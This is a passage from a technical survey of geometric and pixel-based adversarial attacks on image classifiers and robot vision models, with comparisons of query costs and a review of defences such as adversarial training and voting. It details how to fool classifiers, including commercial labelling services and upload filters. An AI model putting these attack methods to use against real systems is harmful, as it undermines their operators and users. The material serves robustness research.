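Their test of smaller changes is more informative. For each object, they took 100 random poses that the network had classified correctly and varied one pose parameter at a time. The smallest change that fooled the network was typically about 10 degrees of yaw, 8 of pitch or 9 of roll. Moving the object 2 pixels sideways or changing its apparent size by 5.4% could also be enough. But the starting poses were random, so many may have been unusual views that the network only just recognized. It might take larger changes to fool the network on an ordinary photograph.

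Varying the same six numbers can also produce targeted attacks. Across the 30 objects, random poses produced 990 of ImageNet's 1,000 labels. Alcorn and colleagues then targeted the 50 most common wrong labels for each object. Random search had a median hit rate of 78%, while search guided by a gradient estimated from small changes in pose had a median hit rate of 92%.

The gradient method had many more queries, which may explain why this result differs from the poor results of gradients on image rotations. Both methods used 300 random poses to find a good starting point. Random search then tried 100 more, while the gradient method took 100 steps with 18 queries each. It described each angle by a sine and a cosine, so it had nine slopes to estimate. If 400 random tries hit a target 78% of the time, 2,100 equally good tries would almost always hit it (own calculation). The target labels also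 favoured random search, because random search had found them.

Poses that fooled Inception-v3 with high confidence also fooled AlexNet 99.9% of the time and ResNet-50 99.4% of the time. The AlexNet figure is weak evidence of transfer, because AlexNet already misclassified 99.7% of random poses of these objects. ResNet-50 gave the same wrong label as Inception-v3 in 27.7% of cases, which is better evidence that the models share weaknesses.

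A point cloud is a list of three-dimensional coordinates, such as a laser scanner produces. Rotating one is simpler than rotating an image because there are no pixels to interpolate or empty corners to fill. The attacker multiplies every coordinate vector by the same rotation matrix, which preserves all distances between points. But if the object can face any way, the three rotation angles make a large search space. Steps of 10 degrees give about 23,000 combinations (own calculation), compared with 31 angles in the grid that Engstrom and colleagues used for flat images. A random or guided search is therefore more practical than a full grid.

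### Moving the camera around real objects

Commercial 3D models let an attacker test any pose, but they may not include a model of the real object. *ViewFool* (Dong, Ruan and colleagues, 2022) builds one from about 100 photographs by training a neural radiance field (NeRF), a network that learns an object's colours and density at each point in space and can then render it from new viewpoints. Three angles and three shifts define the camera's position.

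A single bad viewpoint would be of little use if a small error in placing the camera made the attack fail. ViewFool therefore looks for a whole region of viewpoints, which it describes by a mean and a spread for each of the six numbers. It maximises

average loss + λ × entropy

where the averages are over viewpoints drawn from that region. Entropy measures how spread out the viewpoints are, so a larger λ rewards a wider region.

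The renderer is differentiable, but computing the gradient through a whole 400-by-400-pixel image would take more than 300 gigabytes of graphics memory. ViewFool instead uses NES, which needs only the classifier's outputs. It draws 50 viewpoints, measures their losses, moves and reshapes the region, and repeats this 100 times, for a total of 5,000 queries per object (own calculation).

Dong and colleagues first tested 100 synthetic objects. ResNet-50 misclassified about 19% of ordinary views of them. The table gives its error rate at random viewpoints, at viewpoints from the learned region, and at the centre of that region. The last column is also for the centre, but with the original 3D model instead of the NeRF.

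| Camera freedom | Random viewpoints | Learned region | Centre of region | Centre, original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifts | 38.1% | 55.2% | 67% | 46% |
| Rotations | 51.7% | 84.3% | 96% | 92% |
| Both | 54.0% | 88.8% | 98% | 91% |
| Flat changes only | | 76.9% | 85% | |

Flat changes are in-plane rotations, shifts and changes of size, which a warp of the picture could imitate. They were already effective, but viewing the object from another side raised the error rate at the centre from 85% to 98%.

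The search's advantage over random viewpoints is smaller than it appears in the table, because the first column is an average over random views, not the worst of many. If random views fool the classifier half the time, an attacker who needs only one failure can usually find it within a few tries. The 5,000 queries are useful mainly for finding a region where almost every view fools the classifier.

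The entropy term made the results carry over better from the NeRF to the original 3D models. There, it raised the error rate of a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, from 77% to 88%, but that of ResNet-50 only from 87% to 91%, a difference of four objects. Dong and colleagues ran each test once.

They then photographed eight real objects with a phone and found bad viewpoints. Because they couldn't place the camera exactly, they filmed around those viewpoints. ResNet-50 misclassified 81% to 100% of the frames for seven of the objects, including a pineapple, a shoe and a keyboard. It classified the eighth, an orange, correctly in every frame, which makes sense because an orange looks much the same from every side. Alcorn and colleagues likewise found that classifiers did far better on ball-like objects.

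On one graphics card, the attack took about 6.5 hours to model each object and 4.5 hours to search for viewpoints. Dong and colleagues therefore published 10,000 rendered images from their results as a benchmark, ImageNet-V, that others can use without repeating the search. Most of the 40 classifiers they tested scored 70% to 80% on ordinary views, but none reached 50% on ImageNet-V. The search had targeted ResNet-50, so the other models' low scores show that the failures transfer. All of the models date from 2022 or earlier.

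ViewFool's region has a single centre, so it can miss other bad viewpoints on the far side of the object. *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023) criticises ViewFool for finding viewpoints that vary too little. In *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023), Ruan, Dong and colleagues replaced the single region with a mixture of several in an attack called GMVFool, which they used to build a larger benchmark, ImageNet-V+.

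### Rotated objects in front of a robot

More recent work applies the same kind of search to vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. *Eva-VLA* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) rotates important objects in simulated scenes, with no limit on the three rotation angles.

The search uses CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that draws candidates from a Gaussian distribution. After each round, it moves the distribution towards the best candidates and stretches it in the directions that worked. A candidate scores higher the more it changes the robot's movements from those in the unaltered scene, and it gets a large bonus if the robot fails the task. Movement alone would be a poor measure of failure, because a robot can often complete a task in several ways. Each evaluation runs through a task, so it needs many model queries.

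The tests used LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in four groups. These are the failure rates of OpenVLA, an open model that the researchers had tuned for these tasks:

| Objects | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 15.3% | 11.6% | 20.8% | 46.3% | 23.5% |
| Random rotation | 48% | 53% | 45% | 77% | 56% |
| Searched rotation | 71% | 79% | 83% | 98% | 83% |

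Searching raised the average failure rate by 27 percentage points over random rotation, a much larger increase than it produced for wrinkles. But some of these failures may not be errors of vision. A cup lying on its side is harder to pick up, and nothing can go into an upside-down bowl. Liu and colleagues argue that searching all orientations exposes weaknesses in perception. To separate errors of perception from physical difficulty, they would also need to test a controller that is given the exact position of every object.

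### How the families compare

The success rates below come from different models, tasks and limits, so they can't be used to rank the attacks. The ranges for wrinkles are the share of images classified correctly at first whose prediction then changed (own calculation).

| Attack | Numbers searched | Queries | Result | Physical evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation and shift, grid | 3 | Up to 775 per image | 59% on ImageNet | None in these tests |
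| stAdv | 2 per pixel | Needs gradients | 98.8% or more, targeted, small images | None |
| STBA | 2 per pixel | 205 on average, successes only | 99.5% on ImageNet | None |
| Wrinkles | 17, plus random centres | Up to 350 per image | 33% to 56% on CLIP | None |
| Object pose, random search | 6 | 400 per targeted trial | 78% median hit rate | Similar poses in real photographs |
| ViewFool | 6 means and 6 spreads | 5,000 per object | 98% at the chosen viewpoint | 7 of 8 real objects |
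| Eva-VLA | 3 angles | Many per simulated task | 83% task failure | Simulation only |

Searching over more parameters doesn't necessarily take more queries. STBA has by far the largest search space, yet its average query count is among the lowest, partly because it stops at the first success, while ViewFool always runs to its limit of 5,000 queries.

The attacks differ more clearly in what the attacker must control. Applying a flow field requires access to the digital image before it reaches the model, since nobody could move thousands of points on a real object by separate fractions of a pixel. A viewpoint attack doesn't alter the image file, but the attacker has to position the object or the camera. ViewFool's filmed tests show that the position doesn't have to be exact, although they used only a few still objects, most of them on white paper.

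## What structured search gains and loses against pixel search

Trying ten random rotations and shifts is enough to fool an ordinary ImageNet classifier on more than a third of the images it normally gets right. In 2018, pixel attacks typically needed hundreds or thousands of queries per image, but the best now fool an undefended classifier on almost every image, often within a few dozen queries. Searching over rotations still has an advantage against models trained to resist pixel noise, and when the attacker can't edit the image file.

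### A limit that more queries can't lift

Searching the full 775-point grid of Engstrom and colleagues fools the ImageNet classifier on about 59% of the images it normally gets right. No point on the grid works for the other 41%, so making more than 775 queries per image doesn't help. Yang and colleagues found that a finer grid adds little. Allowing larger rotations would fool the classifier on more images, but the original label might no longer be correct for some of them.

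Pixel attacks have a limit of this kind too, since some images may have no adversarial example within the pixel budget. On undefended models, the usual budgets are generous enough that this hardly matters. The clearest evidence comes from Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*. Their score-based attack uses no gradients, not even estimated ones:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each of which raises or lowers each colour channel by the full budget ε.
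2. Pick a square at a random position and, for each colour channel, choose at random whether to raise or lower the whole square by ε.
3. Query the model, and keep the new square if the margin of the correct class falls.
4. Repeat with squares that shrink on a fixed schedule, until the label changes or the queries run out.

Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision*, reran Square Attack on newer models and compared it with their own attack, RIBA. RIBA learns a probability distribution over low-resolution noise patterns and trains a small network on past queries to predict which patterns will work. All the tests in the table used ImageNet, an L-infinity budget of 0.05 (about 13 brightness levels) and a limit of 10,000 queries. The query figures cover only successful attacks, but so few failed that this makes little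 difference.

| Model | Attack | Success rate | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | Square Attack (2019 test) | 99.7% | 197 | 24 |
| ResNet-50 | Square Attack (2019 test) | 100% | 73 | 11 |
| VGG-16 | Square Attack (2019 test) | 100% | 31 | 1 |
| ViT-B/16 | Square Attack (2026 test) | 99.9% | 204 | 102 |
| ViT-B/16 | RIBA | 100% | 311 | 79 |

A median of 1 means that the random stripes alone fooled VGG-16 on at least half the images. Square Attack had fooled ResNet-50 on about half the images by its eleventh query, while ten random rotations and shifts fooled it on 37%. The stripes seem to work less well on vision transformers, which may explain the higher median on ViT-B/16. Krone and colleagues point out that Square Attack predates vision transformers and that its starting pattern suits convolutional networks.

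Square Attack is also a structured search. Once the size of a new square is fixed, five numbers specify it, two for its position and three for the colour channels (own count). When Andriushchenko and colleagues changed the same number of pixels at scattered positions, with a separate random sign for each value, the average number of queries on ResNet-50 rose from 73 to 401. But Square Attack keeps the squares that help and adds more, so the finished noise can take an enormous number of forms. A rotation attack has only three numbers in total and can't build up a result in this way. Geo-TRAP is closer to Square Attack because it also adds up many simple patterns.

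### When the attacker sees only labels

Square Attack needs scores, and rotations don't. Against attackers who see only the predicted label, the ten-query result looks much better.

RayS, a label-only attack on pixels, changes every pixel value by the same amount and searches for the right pattern of plus and minus signs, flipping large blocks first, then smaller ones. ADBA saves queries by comparing two such patterns at a time. DPAttack, from *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, starts from a pattern based on the image's frequencies and flips whole runs of pixels that share a sign. This cuts the search from about 150,000 dimensions to 6,000–20,000, depending on block size. The table gives the share of ImageNet images on which each attack fooled a ResNet-50. The figures for rotations and shifts are this report's own calculations.

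| Queries allowed | Rotations and shifts | RayS | ADBA | DPAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 37% | 2% | 0% | 37%, with tuning |
| 50 | | 16.5% | 22.5% | 55% |
| 100 | | 25% | 49.5% | 66% |
| 500 | | 70.5% | 87.5% | 92% |
| 775 | 59% | | | |
| 3,000 | 59%, grid exhausted | 97.5% | 99% | 100% |

At ten queries, DPAttack is the only pixel attack that matches random rotations, and only if the attacker already knows which block size works best. The version that chooses a block size for each image uses about 15 queries to do so. Ten random rotations beat RayS and ADBA at 50 queries. By 500 queries, all three pixel attacks have overtaken the full grid.

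The pixel attacks had an L-infinity budget of 0.05, and the test covered only 200 images and a separately trained ResNet-50, so differences of a few percentage points mean little. The results still show fairly clearly that rotations give an attacker without access to scores a quick start, but that the coverage limit then prevents further gains.

### Models trained to resist pixel noise

The ranking reverses on models trained to resist small pixel changes. Engstrom and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network trained on adversarial pixel noise. Its accuracy fell from 80.2% to 19.4% when the attack tried ten random rotations and shifts, and to 6.0% when it tried the full grid. Of the images the network had classified correctly, the attack fooled it on roughly 76% with ten queries and roughly 92% with the grid (own calculation).

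Pixel attacks do much worse than rotations on adversarially trained models. Krone and colleagues tested RIBA on a strong adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, and it succeeded on only 18% of 100 images with up to 10,000 queries per image. A gradient attack with full access to the model also reached 18%, which suggests that RIBA was limited by the pixel budget rather than by a lack of information about the model. DPAttack reached 22.5% on another adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model within 1,000 queries. Both models are newer than the one Engstrom and colleagues tested with rotations, so they might also resist rotations better.

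The contrast is even larger on MNIST. With a pixel budget of 0.3 and up to a million queries per digit (50 runs of 20,000), Square Attack left a well-known adversarially trained model with 88.25% accuracy. Trying 775 rotations and shifts left a similarly trained model with 1.2%. Training on pixel noise had made that model easier to fool with shifts. Its accuracy under the 25 shifts was 34.1%, compared with 89.8% for the ordinary model.

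Neither structured search nor pixel search has better coverage in general. Which one does better against a given model depends on which changes the model has learned to ignore, so an attacker who doesn't know those changes has good reason to try both.

### Reaching a chosen label

A targeted attack with three parameters will usually fail however long it runs. The grid contains 774 altered versions of each image, so it can produce at most 774 of ImageNet's 999 wrong labels. In practice it produces far fewer, because most altered versions keep the correct label and neighbouring ones tend to share a wrong one. If the classifier assigns five different wrong labels across the grid, a randomly chosen target has a 0.5% chance of being among them (own calculation).

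A finer grid doesn't solve this problem. For small changes, the effect on the model's scores is approximately

change in scores = J × change in parameters

where J is a table of slopes with one row per class and one column per parameter. A rotation and shift give J three columns, so the attacker can move the 1,000 scores in only three independent ways. To reach a chosen label, the target's score has to overtake 999 others, and three controls will rarely do that for a target picked in advance. Free pixel noise gives J more than 100,000 columns. Some combination of them can usually raise the target's score while holding the others back, although it may need more than the pixel budget allows (own derivation).

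Large rotations don't follow this approximation, but they have a similar problem. Tilting a photograph of a dog may make the model classify it as another breed, or as something else that looks like a tilted dog, but it adds nothing that resembles, say, a teapot.

Warped noise doesn't have this limit, because the noise adds degrees of freedom that the warp lacks. Geo-TRAP reached the target label on every Jester video with two of the four classifiers. The content an attack adds matters as well as the number of parameters. The STDE video attack reaches chosen labels with about 80 parameters because it pastes in part of a video from the target class.

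Targeted attacks are hard for pixel search too when the attacker sees only labels. In *GuidedRay*, Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured how often a pattern of plus and minus signs leads to the chosen class at any strength up to the full brightness range. They made each pattern by comparing the image with a reference image and recording whether each pixel value was higher or lower. On ImageNet, only 0.5% of patterns led to the target class when the reference came from another class, compared with 10.1% when it came from the target class.

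The GuidedRay attack starts from an image of the target class. It makes copies of the image by rotating, cropping or recolouring it or adding noise, then tests the perturbation from each copy with one query until a perturbation produces the target label. It then refines that perturbation with the RayS search. The rotations can be as large as 180 degrees because they affect only the perturbation, and nobody sees the rotated image.

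Within 5,000 queries, GuidedRay produced the chosen label on 40.2% of ImageNet images. The best of the five rival attacks succeeded on 35.5%, and RayS, which doesn't use a reference image, never succeeded. With 30 reference images instead of one, GuidedRay's success rate rose to 77.4%. These attacks had an L-infinity budget of 0.2, or 51 brightness levels. With a quarter of that budget, DPAttack could cause a wrong label on every image, but any wrong label counted as success.

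Scores help targeted attacks much more than untargeted ones. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023) reports that the best label-only attack at the time succeeded in about 20% of cases within 10,000 queries, while attacks with the full scores almost always succeeded.

### Does the altered image keep its label?

Pixel distance is a poor guide to whether two images look alike when something in them has moved. For example, a handwritten 1 might be a white stroke 3 pixels wide and 20 pixels tall on a black background, with brightness from 0 to 1. Moving the stroke one pixel sideways turns 20 black pixels white and 20 white pixels black. The table compares this with a larger shift and with erasing the digit (own calculation).

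| Change | Pixels changed | L2 distance | L-infinity distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift by 1 pixel | 40 | 6.3 | 1 |
| Shift by 2 pixels | 80 | 8.9 | 1 |
| Erase the digit | 60 | 7.7 | 1 |

Moving the digit two pixels is a bigger change in L2 distance than removing it. The L-infinity distance is the same for both, because each changes some pixel by the maximum amount.

A limit on the angle has the opposite weakness, since the same angle can be harmless for one image and change the meaning of another. A photograph of a cat still shows a cat after a 180-degree rotation, but a 6 becomes a 9, and a classifier that labels it "9" is correct. The 30-degree limit rules out this example, but some untidy digits could become ambiguous with a much smaller tilt.

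Suya and colleagues note that black-box studies usually count successes by comparing the prediction with the original image's true label, assuming that the altered image has the same one. This assumption is safe for faint noise on a photograph, but for a warp, researchers have to make sure it holds, either by setting cautious limits on the warp or by showing the altered images to people.

Pixel noise keeps the label but can look unnatural. Khine, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, describe a trade-off. Searching pixel by pixel leaves visible, meaningless texture. Searching the compressed codes of an image generator gives smoother changes, but offers so few directions that attacks often stall, and the generator never reproduces the original picture exactly. Their attack takes the picture x, its code z₀ and an altered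 code z, and sends the model

x + G(z) − G(z₀)

where G turns a code back into an image. The generator's mistakes mostly cancel in the subtraction, so the original's fine detail survives.

Khine and colleagues also say that this expands the search space from k dimensions to as many as 2k. Both codes can vary in their proof, but during an attack z₀ is fixed as the code of the original picture, so the attacker still has only k numbers to choose (own derivation). The method improves picture quality, but it doesn't avoid the coverage problem by adding dimensions.

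### Is a rotated photograph an attack?

Engstrom and colleagues argue that pixel noise is contrived and unlikely to occur without a malicious attacker, whereas cameras are often tilted and objects are often off-centre. A model that fails on a slight rotation is therefore a problem even when nobody is trying to fool it. A slightly rotated picture also fits their definition of an adversarial example if the rotation changes the model's label.

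One objection is that calling geometric transformations attacks stretches the word. A classifier trained mostly on upright photographs may just be bad at tilted ones, as it may be with foggy ones. Viewers can also see that a picture has been rotated by 25 degrees, whereas a good pixel attack is imperceptible. If any altered image counts as long as people can still name the object, heavy blur and dim light would count too, and a high success rate would be weak evidence of deception.

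Both points have merit, but the objection matters less in practice than it seems, because a visible change can still work as an attack. Someone who uploads a banned picture to an automatic filter doesn't need it to look untouched, and a tilted photograph arouses no suspicion. The tilt does give the attacker away if a person compares the picture with the original. Searching for angles that cause failure is also a different test from measuring accuracy on randomly tilted photographs, since a model can do well on average and still fail badly at a few angles.

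### Editing the file or moving the camera

Pixel attacks need exact control of the image file. Every attacker has that control when an online service accepts uploads, so being able to carry out a rotation physically is no advantage there. DPAttack fooled four commercial image-labelling services with an L-infinity budget of 0.05. It succeeded on every test image with Imagga and Google Cloud Vision, 90% with Baidu and 75% with Tencent, averaging about 20 queries per success.

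Geometric search has an advantage over pixel search when the model's input comes from a camera. A pixel attack that relies on stripes one pixel wide would probably not survive printing and photographing, because a camera's pixels rarely line up with those of the print. Turning or moving the camera needs no printing and leaves no black corners in the image, but it is hard to do precisely, and the angles that fool a model are often scattered among others that don't. An attacker who tilts the camera without any feedback is making one random try, and such a try makes an ordinary ImageNet classifier fail on only about one in six of the images it would otherwise get right (own calculation). To do better, the attacker needs either repeated tries with feedback or a search like ViewFool's, which looks for a whole region of viewpoints that fool the model.

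### Combining rotations with pixel noise

An attacker can combine pixel search with structured search. Engstrom and colleagues ran a gradient attack on pixels at several L-infinity budgets, alone and together with random or grid-searched rotations and shifts. The combined attack lowered accuracy by roughly the sum of the drops from each attack alone.

An additive loss is larger than two unrelated weaknesses would produce. Suppose that noise alone fools a model on 20% of images and rotation alone on 30%. Together they would fool it on 30% if noise worked only on images that rotation already fools, and on 44% if the two weaknesses were unrelated. An additive effect means 50%, so either almost no image is vulnerable to both, or some images resist each change alone but not the two at once (own calculation). The losses can't keep adding at large budgets, since the sum would exceed 100%.

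In *Composite Adversarial Attacks*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2020) automated the choice of which attacks to combine. Their method searches over sequences in which each attack starts from the image the previous one produced. It also chooses each attack's strength and number of steps, with eight possible values for each setting. The pool for attacks without a pixel budget has 20 options, including one that does nothing, so there are about two billion sequences of three, counting the settings (own calculation). A genetic algorithm looks for sequences that fool the model often and need few gradient evaluations.

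In one example, a rotation and shift followed by a single gradient step on the pixels gave an error rate 26% higher than running the two attacks separately and keeping whichever worked. Mao and colleagues explain that the first attack moves the image closer to the decision boundary, which makes the second attack easier. But the sequence also changes the image twice, so part of the gain may come from the larger total change. When their method has to stay within a pixel budget, its pool of attacks contains no rotations.

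Most of these tests gave the attacker the model's gradients. A black-box attacker could instead try ten random rotations of each image, then run a pixel attack on the images the model still classifies correctly. DPAttack averaged 180 queries per image on ResNet-50. Trying rotations first could lower that to about 123 if the remaining images are no harder to attack than average (own calculation). They probably are harder, so the real saving would be smaller.

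### What a fair comparison must hold equal

Suya and colleagues surveyed 164 black-box attacks and found that many studies compare attackers with different resources. They sort attacks by four criteria, all of which must match for a comparison to be fair: whether the attacker can make queries, how much of the output the attacker sees, how much similar data the attacker has, and whether the attacker has other trained models to learn from.

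Using models the attacker owns can greatly reduce the number of queries an attack needs. ODS-RGF used four such models to guide its queries and averaged 1,242 queries, compared with 2,317 for Square Attack, which used none. Suya and colleagues then combined Square Attack with the same four models. They first made adversarial examples on those models, then ran Square Attack only on the images for which these failed. The average dropped to 117 queries, with a success rate of 100%, compared with 97.7% for ODS-RGF.

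*Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) introduces two label-only attacks and compares them with 13 others. Only one of the two uses gradients from the attacker's own models, so each should be compared with attacks that have the same resources.

Averaging query counts over only the successful attacks can also reverse the ranking of two methods. In tests on Inception v3 with an L2 budget, SimBA averaged 651 queries and Square Attack 1,100. But SimBA failed on 35.5% of images and Square Attack on only 7.1%, so Square Attack's average included many difficult images that SimBA's left out. On the images that every attack in the test fooled, Square Attack averaged 352 queries and SimBA 647.

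Copying a rival's results from an earlier paper introduces further differences, such as different images or a different way of counting queries. *STROKE* (2026), which introduces an attack that covers small parts of an image, handles this well. It puts figures from the literature in one table, with a warning that they are "not fully matched reruns", and uses a second table to compare attacks on the same images and hardware, with the same rules for counting queries.

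Suya and colleagues also want studies to report the attacker's computing time, because attacks can rank differently by time than by number of queries. RIBA, for instance, updates its networks 160 times for every query it makes, while a random rotation needs almost no computation. They also recommend harder tests, such as targeted attacks and adversarially trained models, since nearly every attack succeeds in the easy ones.

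None of these rules makes warps comparable with pixel noise, because degrees can't be converted into brightness levels. Limits of 30 degrees for rotation and 0.05 for pixel changes are a choice, and different limits could reverse the result. One could instead show people both kinds of altered image and set the limits so that viewers name the object correctly equally often, or notice the change equally often. The comparisons of rotations and pixel attacks above don't do this, and they also use different images and separately trained models. They are good evidence of large differences, such as 59% against 100% coverage on an undefended ResNet-50, but not of small ones.

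## Defences and guarantees over transformation parameters

An attacker who rotates and shifts an image has only three numbers to choose, which also helps the defender. The defender can sample the allowed transformations densely during training, whereas pixel noise has far too many dimensions to sample this way. The defender can also average the model's predictions over several transformations of each incoming image, and can sometimes prove that no rotation in a given range changes the label.

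### Training on rotated and shifted images

Random augmentation applies a new random rotation and shift to each training image every time it is used. Worst-of-10 training draws ten such combinations for each image and trains on the one with the highest loss. Engstrom and colleagues compared the two methods under their 775-point grid search. The table gives accuracy on unaltered images, then accuracy under the grid search. The "wider range" covers rotations of up to 40 degrees and shifts of up to 13%, beyond the attacker's limits.

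| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.3%, 26.0% | 92.6%, 2.8% | 76.0%, 31.4% |
| L-infinity pixel noise | 98.7%, 1.2% | 80.2%, 6.0% | |
| Random augmentation | 99.5%, 95.8% | 90.0%, 58.9% | 66.0%, 32.9% |
| Worst-of-10 | 99.5%, 97.3% | 91.3%, 69.2% | 76.1%, 52.8% |
| Worst-of-10, wider range | 99.4%, 97.9% | 91.0%, 71.2% | 74.6%, 50.2% |
| The same, with voting | 99.4%, 98.5% | 93.4%, 81.5% | 73.4%, 56.2% |

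Random augmentation nearly solves the problem on MNIST but adds only 1.5 percentage points on ImageNet, probably because it rarely samples the transformations that fool the model. If 2% of transformations fool the model on some image, random augmentation draws one of them in 2% of passes over that image. Worst-of-10 training draws ten transformations per pass, so it draws at least one that fools the model in 18% of passes (own calculation). It then usually trains on one of these, since they tend to have the highest loss.

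The ImageNet comparison may overstate the advantage of worst-of-10 training. The augmented model lost 10 points of accuracy on unaltered photographs. The worst-of-10 model also trained on transformed images but lost none, so something else may have hurt the augmented model. Of the images each model classified correctly before transformation, the grid search fooled the standard model on 59%, the augmented model on 50% and the worst-of-10 model on 31% (own calculation). By this measure augmentation did help, but much less than worst-of-10 training.

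Worst-of-10 training takes roughly six times as long as standard training, because the model evaluates ten candidates before each update. Using the whole grid would take nearly 400 times as long as standard training (own calculation, assuming an update takes about as long as an evaluation). In Yang and colleagues' experiments, raising the number of candidates from 10 to 20 improved accuracy only slightly and took about three times as long.

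Defenders also need a strong attack to test the defended model. Under the gradient attack, the augmented ImageNet model had 66.05% accuracy, slightly above its 65.96% on unaltered images. The grid search cut its accuracy in half, so a defender who ran only the gradient attack would have wrongly concluded that the model was immune to rotations and shifts.

How empty corners are filled also matters in training. A CIFAR-10 model trained with black filling did much worse against mirrored filling. Alternating between the two during training largely fixed this, giving 57.0% grid accuracy with black filling and 52.6% with mirrored filling.

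Yang and colleagues improved on worst-of-10 training with invariance regularisation, which penalises the model for giving different outputs for an image x and its transformed version x′. One version of the training loss is

loss(f(x′), y) + λ × D(f(x′), f(x))

where y is the correct label, D measures the difference between two sets of predicted probabilities and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Grid accuracy rose from 71.2% to 77.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 90.4% to 92.7% on the house numbers of SVHN.

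The penalty also works without the search for a bad transformation. Adding it to random augmentation raised CIFAR-10 grid accuracy from 58.3% to 73.5%, slightly more than worst-of-10 training reached without the penalty, and took a fraction of the computation. Yang and colleagues chose λ by its grid accuracy on the test images, which slightly inflates these results, but training with the penalty beat training without it over a wide range of λ values.

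They also proved that, with unlimited data, a model can resist rotations without losing accuracy on unaltered images, provided that rotating an image never changes its correct label. The proof doesn't cover limited data, where results were mixed. Compared with standard training, worst-of-10 training with the penalty raised accuracy on unaltered images from 95.5% to 96.1% on SVHN but lowered it from 92.1% to 90.4% on CIFAR-10.

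### Voting and straightening the image

A defender can also transform the image at inference time. Engstrom and colleagues classify several copies of it, each randomly rotated by up to 15 degrees and shifted by up to 5% of the image size, and return the most common label. The model needs no retraining, but each prediction takes several evaluations.

Voting works well only if the model is already accurate under most transformations. It lowered grid accuracy from 26.0% to 18.8% on the standard MNIST model, and lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 12 points on the standard CIFAR-10 model. An attacker may already have rotated the image by 30 degrees, so the defender's extra rotation can bring the total to 45, far beyond the rotations a standard model has learned to handle. After worst-of-10 training over the wider range, voting raised grid accuracy by 10 points on CIFAR-10 and 6 on ImageNet.

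Canonicalisation instead tries to undo the attacker's rotation. It estimates the image's pose, rotates the image to a standard pose, and passes it to an ordinary classifier. With a perfect estimate, every rotated copy would reach the classifier as nearly the same image, apart from cropped corners and interpolation blur. The defender can train a network to estimate the pose, or try a range of angles at test time and keep the image that a separate model rates as most upright. With steps of 5 degrees, that search leaves an error of up to 2.5 degrees even when the model picks the best angle (own calculation). A bad estimate can also tilt an image that was already upright.

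Yang and colleagues tested two networks with a learned straightening step on SVHN. Without rotated training images, the Spatial Transformer Network kept 36.7% accuracy under the grid search and the Equivariant Transformer Network 13.2%, compared with 18.9% for an ordinary network. Training on random rotations raised these figures to 79.3%, 84.2% and 82.6%, respectively. The ordinary network reached 92.7% with worst-of-10 training and the invariance penalty, so better training helped more than the straightening step in these tests.

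Equivariant networks are designed so that rotating the input changes their activations in a predictable way. The one that Yang and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10 handles quarter turns exactly, but the attacker could rotate images by at most 30 degrees. The network's accuracy under the grid search was only 16.9%, but it rose to 71.6% when training included random rotations.

Protection built in for one transformation may not extend to another. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) made networks less sensitive to shifts by averaging their internal signals over all positions. Under rotation and scaling, the modified networks did no better than the original.

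### Training on pixel noise does not stop rotations

Adversarial training on L-infinity noise is the standard defence against pixel attacks, but it gives little protection against rotations and shifts. In the first table, this training sharply lowered grid accuracy on MNIST but raised it slightly on CIFAR-10, so the results don't show that training against noise generally makes a model worse at handling rotations.

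Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, examined an MNIST model trained on noise and found that its first layer had learned to ignore brightness below a threshold. Most pixels in these images are black, so small noise can't raise them above the threshold. The threshold blocks the noise, but the model learns nothing from it about where a stroke may appear.

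### Can one model resist both?

Tramèr and Boneh proved that a trade-off between the two kinds of robustness is nearly unavoidable in a simple artificial task. In that task, each image has one strong pixel that indicates the class and many faint ones that each carry very little evidence.

For example, suppose the strong pixel averages +1 or −1 depending on the class, with a standard deviation of 0.5, so it gives the right answer 97.7% of the time. Each of 10,000 faint pixels averages +0.02 or −0.02 with a standard deviation of 1, and their sum is also right 97.7% of the time. An attacker who may change every pixel by 0.04 can reverse all the faint averages. The sum is then right only 2.3% of the time, but the strong pixel is barely affected, so a classifier that must resist noise has to rely on the strong pixel. An attacker who may shift the image by 3 pixels each way can move that pixel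 to any of 49 positions and hide it among the faint ones. Adding up all 49 positions gives the right answer only about 61% of the time (own calculations).

In real photographs, unlike in this task, an object covers many neighbouring pixels that move together, and a network can learn to recognise it in a new place. The proof shows that a trade-off can exist, but only experiments can show how large it is for real images.

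Tramèr and Boneh therefore trained models on whichever attack was more effective on each image, either noise or a rotation and shift. The table gives the average accuracy under the two attacks, then the accuracy when the attacker can choose the more effective one for each image. The last row combines the best results of the two specialised models (the CIFAR-10 average was calculated for this report).

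| Trained on | MNIST: average, attacker's choice | CIFAR-10: average, attacker's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel noise | 45.8%, 0.2% | 40.0%, 8.7% |
| Rotations and shifts | 47.3%, 0.0% | 41.3%, 0.0% |
| The stronger attack on each image | 87.6%, 83.8% | 72.4%, 65.7% |
| Best possible without a trade-off | 93.0%, 91.4% | 76.8%, 71.0% |

Jointly trained models fell only 5 to 8 percentage points short of the ideal, whereas each specialised model failed almost completely against the attack it hadn't trained on. The jointly trained CIFAR-10 models resisted both attacks on all their training images, so their shortfall appears only on new images. Tramèr and Boneh suspect that the models memorised the training images because they couldn't find features that survive both attacks. More training data might reduce the shortfall.

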